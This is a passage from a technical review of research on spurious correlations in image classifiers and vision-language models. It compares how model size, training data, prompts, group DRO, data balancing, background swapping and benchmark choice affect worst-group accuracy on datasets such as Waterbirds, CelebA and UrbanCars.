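Large models are usually trained on more data and process images in finer detail, so a simple correlation can't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that differed only in size, with the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size. Pairing each model with every larger one in its set gives 26 comparisons.

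On ImageNet, the larger model did better in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it fell by 4.2, but the results were split almost evenly, with 12 gains, 13 losses and a tie. Some sets show how erratic the changes were:

| Models, from smallest to largest | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B data | 72.8% → 48.8% → 70.0% → 78.4% |
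| CLIPA, DataComp data, lower resolution | 52.8% → 79.2% → 58.4% |
| SigLIP2, WebLI data, lowest resolution | 82.4% → 34.4% → 50.4% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2 data, higher resolution | 76.8% → 31.2% |

The average loss comes mainly from SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2. The nine comparisons within these families have a mean loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 have a mean gain of about 1.5. Larger sets of models also count more in the average, because a set of four contributes six comparisons and a set of two only one. Comparing just the smallest and largest model in each set gives a mean loss of 10.8 points, with four gains, six losses and one tie.

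These 26 comparisons show that a larger model can be much worse on UrbanCars than a smaller one from the same family. They are not independent, because the same model appears in several of them and some sets differ only in image resolution, so they don't show that increasing size generally lowers worst-group accuracy by 4 points.

These swings are too large to come from the chance selection of test images. Most UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests groups of 250 photographs and a standard error of about 3 points. Scores can also change greatly with resolution alone. At higher resolution, the largest SigLIP2 model rose from 50.4% to 73.6%, while the largest MetaCLIP2 model fell from 52.0% to 31.2%.

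### How much depends on the prompts?

For UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues completed the phrase "a photo of a … car" with "compact", "sports" or "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" or "pickup" for country cars. Naming car types avoids the words "urban" and "country", which might match the scenery instead of the car.

The phrases also have problems. "A photo of a truck car" is unusual English, and none of the phrases mentions vans, which UrbanCars counts as country cars. If a model matches vans to "compact", its accuracy on country cars will fall regardless of the background. A model could also associate "jeep" or "pickup" with the countryside more strongly than it associates "sedan" with a city.

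The wording may also bias a model towards "urban" or "country", which would lower its worst-group accuracy even if it separates the two kinds of car well. Differences in this bias between models could explain the erratic results.

To check their prompts, the researchers repeated both tests with the 80 sentence patterns commonly used for ImageNet. On UrbanCars, the correlation with the number of parameters rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation with the amount of data rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Their general conclusion held, because the number of parameters was still the weaker predictor. But by the paper's own test, a correlation of 0.19 across 194 models is statistically significant, whereas 0.05 is not. The choice of prompts therefore affects whether model size appears to have no relation to the UrbanCars results or a weak positive one.

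Statistical significance also means less here than it would for 194 unrelated models, because 85 of the 194 are CLIP models with the same basic architecture, and many models share a training set. A property of one popular dataset could affect dozens of results.

### Data size and data quality

The effect of more data seems to level off. CommonPool is a collection of unfiltered web images available in several sizes, and its models had these average results:

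| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

The average on UrbanCars rose by 41 points as the dataset grew to a billion images, then stayed about the same. Some of the correlation with data size therefore comes from models that can hardly recognise anything. A model with 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet probably fails on UrbanCars for reasons that have little to do with spurious cues. On CelebA, by contrast, most of the improvement came between 1 billion and 12.8 billion images. The models in each row may also differ in size and architecture, so neither pattern isolates the effect of data size.

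Sarridis and colleagues also credit curation, the selection of better images and captions. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B collection averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. They attribute the entire difference to curation.

That attribution is too strong. DFNDR-2B comes from the paper that introduced the MobileCLIP2 models, and the averages for the dataset and the model family are almost the same, so the comparison probably reflects the models' design and training as well as their data. DFNDR-2B also adds "dataset reinforcement" to the filtering used for other DFN collections. DFN-2B, which lacks this reinforcement, averaged only 62.8%.

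Results differ for other pairs in the same study. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection from the same source as CommonPool-1B, were 23 points more accurate on ImageNet and 28 points better on CelebA's worst group than CommonPool-1B models, but both groups averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. Models trained on MetaCLIP-400M, another curated set, averaged 47.5%, below the unfiltered CommonCrawl models. Curation can clearly improve recognition in general, but there is no particular reason to expect a filter designed to match images with captions to remove a link between cars and their surroundings. If anything, a caption that correctly mentions both a truck and a farm preserves that link.

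In seven sets of models that shared a family, image resolution and patch size, those trained on larger or curated datasets tended to do better. This is stronger evidence than the overall averages, although the size of the effect depended on the architecture.

Finer image detail had a smaller effect. Increasing only the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six of seven comparisons, by 6.8 points on average, but raised it slightly on CelebA. Increasing the image resolution raised UrbanCars results by 3.4 points on average but did not improve CelebA results. Extra detail may help more on UrbanCars because a car covers only part of the image, whereas a face fills much of a CelebA portrait.

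### Separating true images from misleading ones

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) found a steadier benefit from model size in another test of CLIP models. The test measured whether a model scores real examples of a class higher than images that merely contain something associated with it.

To find misleading images, the researchers broke down a CLIP model's image representation into thousands of components that respond to recognisable features. They then looked for images that did not belong to a class but closely matched its name, and checked which components were responsible. They flagged a component if it contributed much more to the match than it usually did for real examples of the class. After reviewing the flagged components by hand, they had 232 kinds of failure, of which only 57 involved spurious correlations. Most of the others came from ambiguous names, such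 as "crane" for both a bird and a machine, or from writing in the image.

AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen true image scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. It is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. Larger CLIP models consistently had higher AUROC, both on the misleading images and on ordinary images from other classes.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a general lean towards one answer doesn't affect it. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars also depends on where the boundary between the two answers lies. This difference could reconcile the two studies, since a larger model might rank cars correctly more often and still have a badly placed boundary. The published averages aren't enough to confirm this explanation, and the tests also use different images and cues.

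The evidence for size has limits here too. The researchers selected misleading images that gave trouble to a ViT-B/16 in particular, one of the smaller models. The largest model, a ViT-H/14, was also trained on a different dataset, DFN-5B. The fairest comparison is between the ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14, which were both trained on DataComp, but the image selection still puts the smaller model at a disadvantage.

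Prompts mattered less for spurious correlations in this test than the UrbanCars results might suggest. Longer class descriptions raised AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.135 for ambiguous words but changed it by only −0.001 for spurious correlations. A more precise description helps when a model associates the class name with the wrong meaning, but not much when it has the right meaning and associates it with the wrong part of the picture.

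### Chat models that can see

Many people now use multimodal chat models, which answer questions about an image in words rather than choosing among descriptions as the CLIP models above do. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers built four groups of images according to whether an object and its usual context were each present. They asked the models whether the object was in the image, so guessing would be right about half the time.

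| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | MM-SpuBench, a separate test of spurious cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 32.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 62.7% | 46.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 47.5% | 60.1% |

Before the paper's corrective training, all three models did worse than guessing on at least one group, and the more recent Qwen3.5 was no better overall than Qwen3-VL. It was 14 points worse on MM-SpuBench. Since the models are similar in size and differ in design, the comparison can't show whether larger chat models rely less on context.

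A model could score low on the worst group because it detects absent objects in familiar settings or because it misses objects in unfamiliar ones. In separate tests with the object absent, an uncorrected model predicted that it was present in 56% to 65% of the images. One of these tests masked the object. A mask that follows the object's outline can reveal what was there, as in the No-FG version of ImageNet-9, so these errors don't necessarily mean that the background was responsible. But the rate was also 65% when the researchers filled the hole with plausible scenery, so the outline probably doesn't explain most of these errors.

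The high rates apply to images in which the context strongly suggests the missing object, so they don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. On Causal-HalBench, which compares original images with edited versions, the three models' accuracy on questions about contextual objects fell by only 3.5 to 5.1 points after the edit. Results for the same model can also vary with the test. LLaVA answered 48.6% of 4,000 questions from the AMBER benchmark correctly, yet the paper reports an F1 score of 87.0 on the full benchmark, a measure that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms.

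## Do methods that raise worst-group accuracy work across benchmarks?

Larger models don't reliably fix failures on minority groups, so many researchers change the training method instead. Measured by worst-group accuracy, this works well on Waterbirds and CelebA. Published results for standard training range from about 40% to 77%, while several other methods reach about 90%. It is less clear whether these methods help on other datasets, and what a network has learned when its worst-group accuracy rises.

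### How group DRO works

Other researchers had already proposed group DRO for changes in the mix of labels or data sources when Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious correlations. It replaces the average loss over all images with the average loss in the worst group:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

The 56 waterbirds on land can then matter more than the 3,498 landbirds on land if the network does worse on them. The worst group can change during training, so the algorithm gives each group a share $q_g$, with the shares adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

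1. Pick a group at random and draw an image from it.
2. Compute the network's loss $\ell$ on that image.
3. Multiply the group's share by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the shares so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the image, by an amount proportional to the group's share.

Suppose four groups start with equal shares, three of them have a loss of 0.1, the fourth has a loss of 1.5, and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the losses stayed the same, the fourth group's share would grow from 25% to 57% after 100 updates of each group. In real training, the larger share makes the network improve on that group, so the group's loss falls and another group can overtake it.

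An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found that changing each group's weight gradually made training more stable. Their version takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

### Why it needs regularisation

With the usual training settings, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA as standard training, 41.1%. It improved on standard training only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting every training image, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early. The table gives group DRO's worst-group accuracy.

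| Regularisation | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to convergence | 100.0% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 97.5% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 74.2% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. Regularisation alone doesn't help either, since standard training with the strong penalty scored only 21.3% on Waterbirds. The penalty makes the network misclassify some training images, and group DRO keeps most of those errors from falling on one group.

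Without strong regularisation, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for standard training, but it did no better than standard training on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues still describe it as no improvement overall. Both Waterbirds networks ended with perfect training accuracy, so the weight group DRO gave each group may have affected what the network learned before the losses approached zero.

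Even with the strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and test than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where *C* is a constant chosen on the validation set. With *C* = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the algorithm gives the smaller group more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

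### Simpler methods

A researcher who has group labels can also give the groups fixed weights, or draw from each group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared equal sampling with group DRO, using the validation set to choose the settings for each method:

| | Standard training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

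Equal sampling produced almost nine-tenths of group DRO's gain on both datasets. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing classes or groups, either by reweighting the data or by discarding images from the larger ones, matched the best methods of the time. Balancing was also faster and added no settings to tune.

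Fixed group weights can still fail where group DRO succeeds. Suppose one classifier has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, a second has losses of 1 and 0, and a third has a loss of 0.6 on both. Whatever weights a researcher gives the groups, one of the first two classifiers has a weighted average loss of 0.5 or less, so reweighting never selects the third. Group DRO selects it because its worst-group loss is 0.6, while the other two each have a worst-group loss of 1. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind. They also report that, on a text dataset, sampling groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO.

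Other methods need fewer group labels. Just Train Twice trains a network, treats the examples it gets wrong as a guess at the minority groups, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lists the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 83.8%, against 62.6% for standard training.

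Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), refits only the final layer of a conventionally trained network, using a dataset with equal-sized groups. The same paper lists 90.2% for it on Waterbirds. This result supports the earlier evidence that standard training learns useful features of the birds but weights them badly.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) changes the images instead of their weights. One person marked the squares of a 16 × 16 grid that contained part of the bird in each of 287 Waterbirds images, which took just over four hours. A small network trained on these marks separated bird from background in the rest of the training set, and a second network filled the holes where the birds had been. During training, each bird appears on a background from a randomly chosen class, much as in training on Mixed-Rand.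 Worst-group accuracy was more than 2 points above the 90.7% that the researchers measured for DFR.

| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training images | Usually |
| Reweighting or subsampling groups | All training images | Usually |
| Just Train Twice | None | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Images used to refit the last layer | Usually |
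| Background swapping | None, but rough masks for a few hundred images | None |

Group labels only cover cues that somebody has thought to label. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious cues, group DRO with labels for one cue made networks rely more on the other. Background swapping has a similar limit, because whoever draws the masks has to know that the spurious cue is in the background.

Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Group DRO's results on Waterbirds fit this conclusion. It scored 91.4% when Sagawa and colleagues chose the network by worst-group validation accuracy, but 82.2% in the background-swapping paper, which used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the stopping point may not explain the whole difference.

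### Training sets without exceptions

Reweighting can only emphasise images already in the training set. The background-swapping paper tested what happens when none of those images contradict the spurious cue, using Waterbirds without its minority groups and two datasets of generated images, Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles. In the many-to-many version of Spawrious, the test set swaps the training backgrounds between groups of dog breeds. Spurious Vehicles, which the paper introduced, does the same with four types of vehicle. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

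| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds without minority groups | Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 4.8% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 39.1% | 9.2% |
| Background swapping | Above 92.7% | 92.2% | 64.3% | 87.2% |

Without the minority groups in the training data, group DRO and DFR did no better than standard training. On Waterbirds, the two remaining groups are the same as the two classes, so balancing them doesn't help the model separate bird from background. A method's good score on the ordinary Waterbirds therefore depends on 240 training images in which the bird and background don't match, and another dataset may not have such images.

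Background swapping works without these images because it creates its own, but it isn't the best method on every benchmark. On the easiest one-to-one version of Spawrious, where a shared background partly breaks the correlation, it scored 88.9%, below standard training (89.1%) and group DRO (91.9%).

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applies a related idea to vision-language models before they see the task's training data. The researchers paste an object onto many random backgrounds, average the model's features for the resulting images, and train the model to produce that average for the object on any background. On Waterbirds without minority groups, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier using CLIP's features from 24.5% to 91.8%. Ordinary training on the same pasted images reached 71.4%, so seeing more backgrounds does not explain the whole gain.

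That 91.8% is less surprising given that the pasted images used birds from CUB and scenes from Places, the two collections behind Waterbirds. The model had seen birds on mismatched backgrounds, though not in the Waterbirds training set. But worst-group accuracy also rose by more than 10 points on two tasks with unedited CounterAnimal photographs, so the benefit isn't limited to pasted images. The researchers say their method would not work on CelebA, where the spurious cue is part of the face. Background swapping has the same limitation.

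### What does a higher score show?

A method can raise worst-group accuracy in at least three ways. It can make the network rely less on the spurious cue, predict one class more often, or better fit the rare training images and very similar ones.

The threshold is the easiest of these to check. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) multiplies a class's score after training by each of 401 factors, from about 1/17,000 to 17,000, and records the average and worst-group accuracy each time. These pairs trace a curve for the standard network. If another method's result lies on the curve, a researcher could have got it by moving the standard network's threshold. If it lies above the curve, with higher worst-group accuracy at the same average, the method has changed something else.

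Results from two papers suggest that group DRO does more than move the threshold on CelebA. Wei and colleagues rescaled a standard network's scores and got 79.4% accuracy on the worst group and 90.7% on average. Group DRO did better on both, with 88.9% and 92.9%. Still, moving the threshold alone raised worst-group accuracy by 34.5 points, compared with 41.1 for group DRO. Much of a typical gain on CelebA is therefore available without changing how the network uses gender.

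On Waterbirds, rescaling gained only about 6 points. Lowering the threshold for "waterbird" raises accuracy for waterbirds on land but reduces it for landbirds on water, so one threshold can't improve accuracy on both minority groups.

The published accuracies also put an upper limit on how much the background can still affect accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' best group DRO network has a weighted average accuracy of 93.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. Landbirds on land carry 73% of the weight, and accuracy on every other group is at least 91.4%, so accuracy on landbirds on land can be at most 94.3%. The network can therefore be at most 3 points more accurate for landbirds on land than for landbirds on water. In Liu and colleagues' standard network, the difference was 26 points.

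Equal group accuracies still don't show that the network ignores the background for each bird. It may have learned how to handle the particular kinds of waterbird that appeared over land in training. The measurement that would separate all three explanations is a background swap behind birds that the network has not seen, before and after the change in training. Let *s* be the network's score for "waterbird" minus its score for "landbird", before it converts the scores to probabilities. The average effect of the background over *n* birds is then

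$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ s(\text{bird } i \text{ on water}) - s(\text{bird } i \text{ on land}) \right].$$

Moving the threshold adds the same number to both scores, so *D* doesn't change. If the network has learned to rely less on the background, *D* should fall for every kind of bird. If it has only fitted the rare images better, *D* should fall mainly for species that resemble the mismatched birds in training.

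A strong penalty on large weights can shrink all of a network's scores, which would reduce *D* without changing any answers. Researchers should therefore compare *D* with the difference in score between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background, and count how often the answer changes.

### New species in the same group

Jo, Kim and Chae's species test comes close to this measurement. Its waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. Seabirds still appear over water in training, so a network that ignored the background would have learned to recognise them. Jo, Kim and Chae changed two other datasets in a similar way. They rotated the digits in one Colored MNIST group by 90 degrees at test, and on CelebA they tested only blond men with glasses. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after each change.

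| Method | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% → 91.7% | 73.1% → 65.9% | 89.3% → 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.2% → 79.1% | 73.3% → 42.9% | 89.3% → 60.6% |
| DFR | 90.2% → 89.2% | 59.8% → 28.0% | 80.7% → 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% → 84.4% | 72.6% → 65.3% | 91.0% → 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% → 93.7% | 73.6% → 71.8% | 90.4% → 72.1% |

LISA trains on blends of two images that share a label but not the spurious cue, or share the cue but not the label. PDE starts training on a small set with groups of equal size, then adds more images in stages. All five methods use group labels in training.

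On the original Waterbirds, the five methods are within 2 points of each other. With the new species, the gap between the best and worst is almost 15 points. LISA lost 10 points and PDE about 6, though PDE's results varied considerably between runs. Both methods' original scores therefore seem to depend partly on training images of similar species over land. Seabirds might also be harder to recognise than waterfowl, but group DRO's 91.7% suggests that this is not a large part of the explanation.

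The losses are probably larger than the table shows, because the mislabelled landbirds lower only the original scores. With those labels corrected, group DRO's original score is 94.1%, so its apparent gain of 1 point becomes a loss of 2.4. Jo and colleagues don't give corrected scores for LISA, DFR or PDE. If the correction raised LISA's original score as much as group DRO's, LISA would lose almost 14 points.

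Average accuracy would not have revealed the problem. LISA's average on Waterbirds was 91.8% with the original species and 94.2% with the new ones.

Jo and colleagues' own method extends group DRO by making each training image slightly harder to classify. Just before the last layer, it moves the network's representation of the image in the direction that most increases the loss, then applies group DRO to the resulting losses. The permitted distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group, so representations of waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as those of landbirds on land. The method protects against small differences from the training images without the researcher having to name them. It kept the highest score in all three tests, but still lost 18 points on blond men with glasses.

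### Do benchmarks agree on the best method?

Even on the unchanged datasets in that table, DFR's performance relative to group DRO varies. It is level with group DRO on Waterbirds, but almost 9 points behind on CelebA and 13 behind on Colored MNIST.

Bell and colleagues examined such disagreements using results that Yang and colleagues published in 2023 for a large set of methods. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies. Accuracies on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in another published collection, WILDS.

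Bell and colleagues find that methods' scores vary about equally on Waterbirds and NICO++ (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points). They therefore rule out one possible explanation, that methods score so close to the maximum on one of these benchmarks that their order is arbitrary.

Small test groups are a more plausible source of disagreement. If the worst group in NICO++ has only 15 photographs, as its scores suggest, each photograph changes the group's accuracy by almost 7 points. With about 22 methods, a correlation between −0.42 and 0.42 would not differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The rankings are therefore better evidence that success on Waterbirds doesn't predict success on NICO++ than that it predicts failure.

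The top-scoring method can change even within one benchmark. In Bell and colleagues' own experiments, LISA scored highest on Waterbirds at 87.0%, followed by reweighting at 86.7%. The standard error for a group of 642 birds is about 1.3 points, so this difference is weak evidence that LISA is better.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement arises because not every dataset is a valid test of these methods. They propose three requirements:

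1. **Standard training fails.** A network with standard training should be much less accurate on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. **Methods differ.** The benchmark should give different methods different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Similar benchmarks agree.** Two benchmarks on which the spurious cue causes similar difficulty should rank methods similarly. They measure that difficulty by *K*, the comparison of a reweighted network with a standard one, and check how quickly the correlation between benchmarks falls as their values of *K* move apart.

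A score of 0.41 on the third requirement means that the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in *K*. These are the results for eight image benchmarks, including CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with groups based on patients' race and gender:

| Benchmark | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement score | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
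| Citybirds | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | Reweighting |
| CelebA | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | CBLoss |
| Colored MNIST | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA |
| MetaShift | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | Resampling |
| ImageNet-9 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | Group DRO |

Seven different methods each come first on at least one of the eight benchmarks. ImageNet-9 meets none of the requirements. Animals vs. Plants, which was designed to have no usable spurious cue, meets the first two requirements but not the third.

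ImageNet-9 fails largely because this comparison uses its nine classes as the groups, so no method receives information about backgrounds. This is a good reason not to rank group-based methods on that version, but it doesn't count against the background gap, which doesn't depend on those groups.

The tests have limits, some of which Bell and colleagues point out. The tests require group labels, and a few outlying methods can inflate a standard deviation. Similar scores could also mean that all the methods are equally weak, although the researchers think this is unlikely when the methods include standard training.

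The line between passing and failing is also unclear. Animals vs. Plants passes the second requirement with a spread of 2.96 points, while ImageNet-9 fails it with 2.16. The third requirement depends on correlations with at most ten other benchmarks. Two of the eleven, Waterbirds and Citybirds, are close copies of each other, and their agreement raises both their scores, which are the highest in the table.

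### Choosing a method for a new dataset

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating *K*, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best there. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one and comparing the advice with using resampling, the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks.

Choosing by the closest benchmark gave higher worst-group accuracy on five of the eight datasets, the same on one and lower on two. The gains were never much above 2 points. On MetaShift, this approach led to LISA, which scored 72.3%, when resampling would have scored 80.0%. Across all eight datasets, it lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of about half a point.

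Methods that balance the data were more dependable. Reweighting, resampling, group DRO and CRT typically scored high and varied little between benchmarks. Resampling beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, and the two were within 2.5 points of each other on every dataset except MetaShift, where the gap was 4 points. This agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' argument for simple balancing. A researcher who has group labels and some mismatched training images has little reason to start with anything more complicated.
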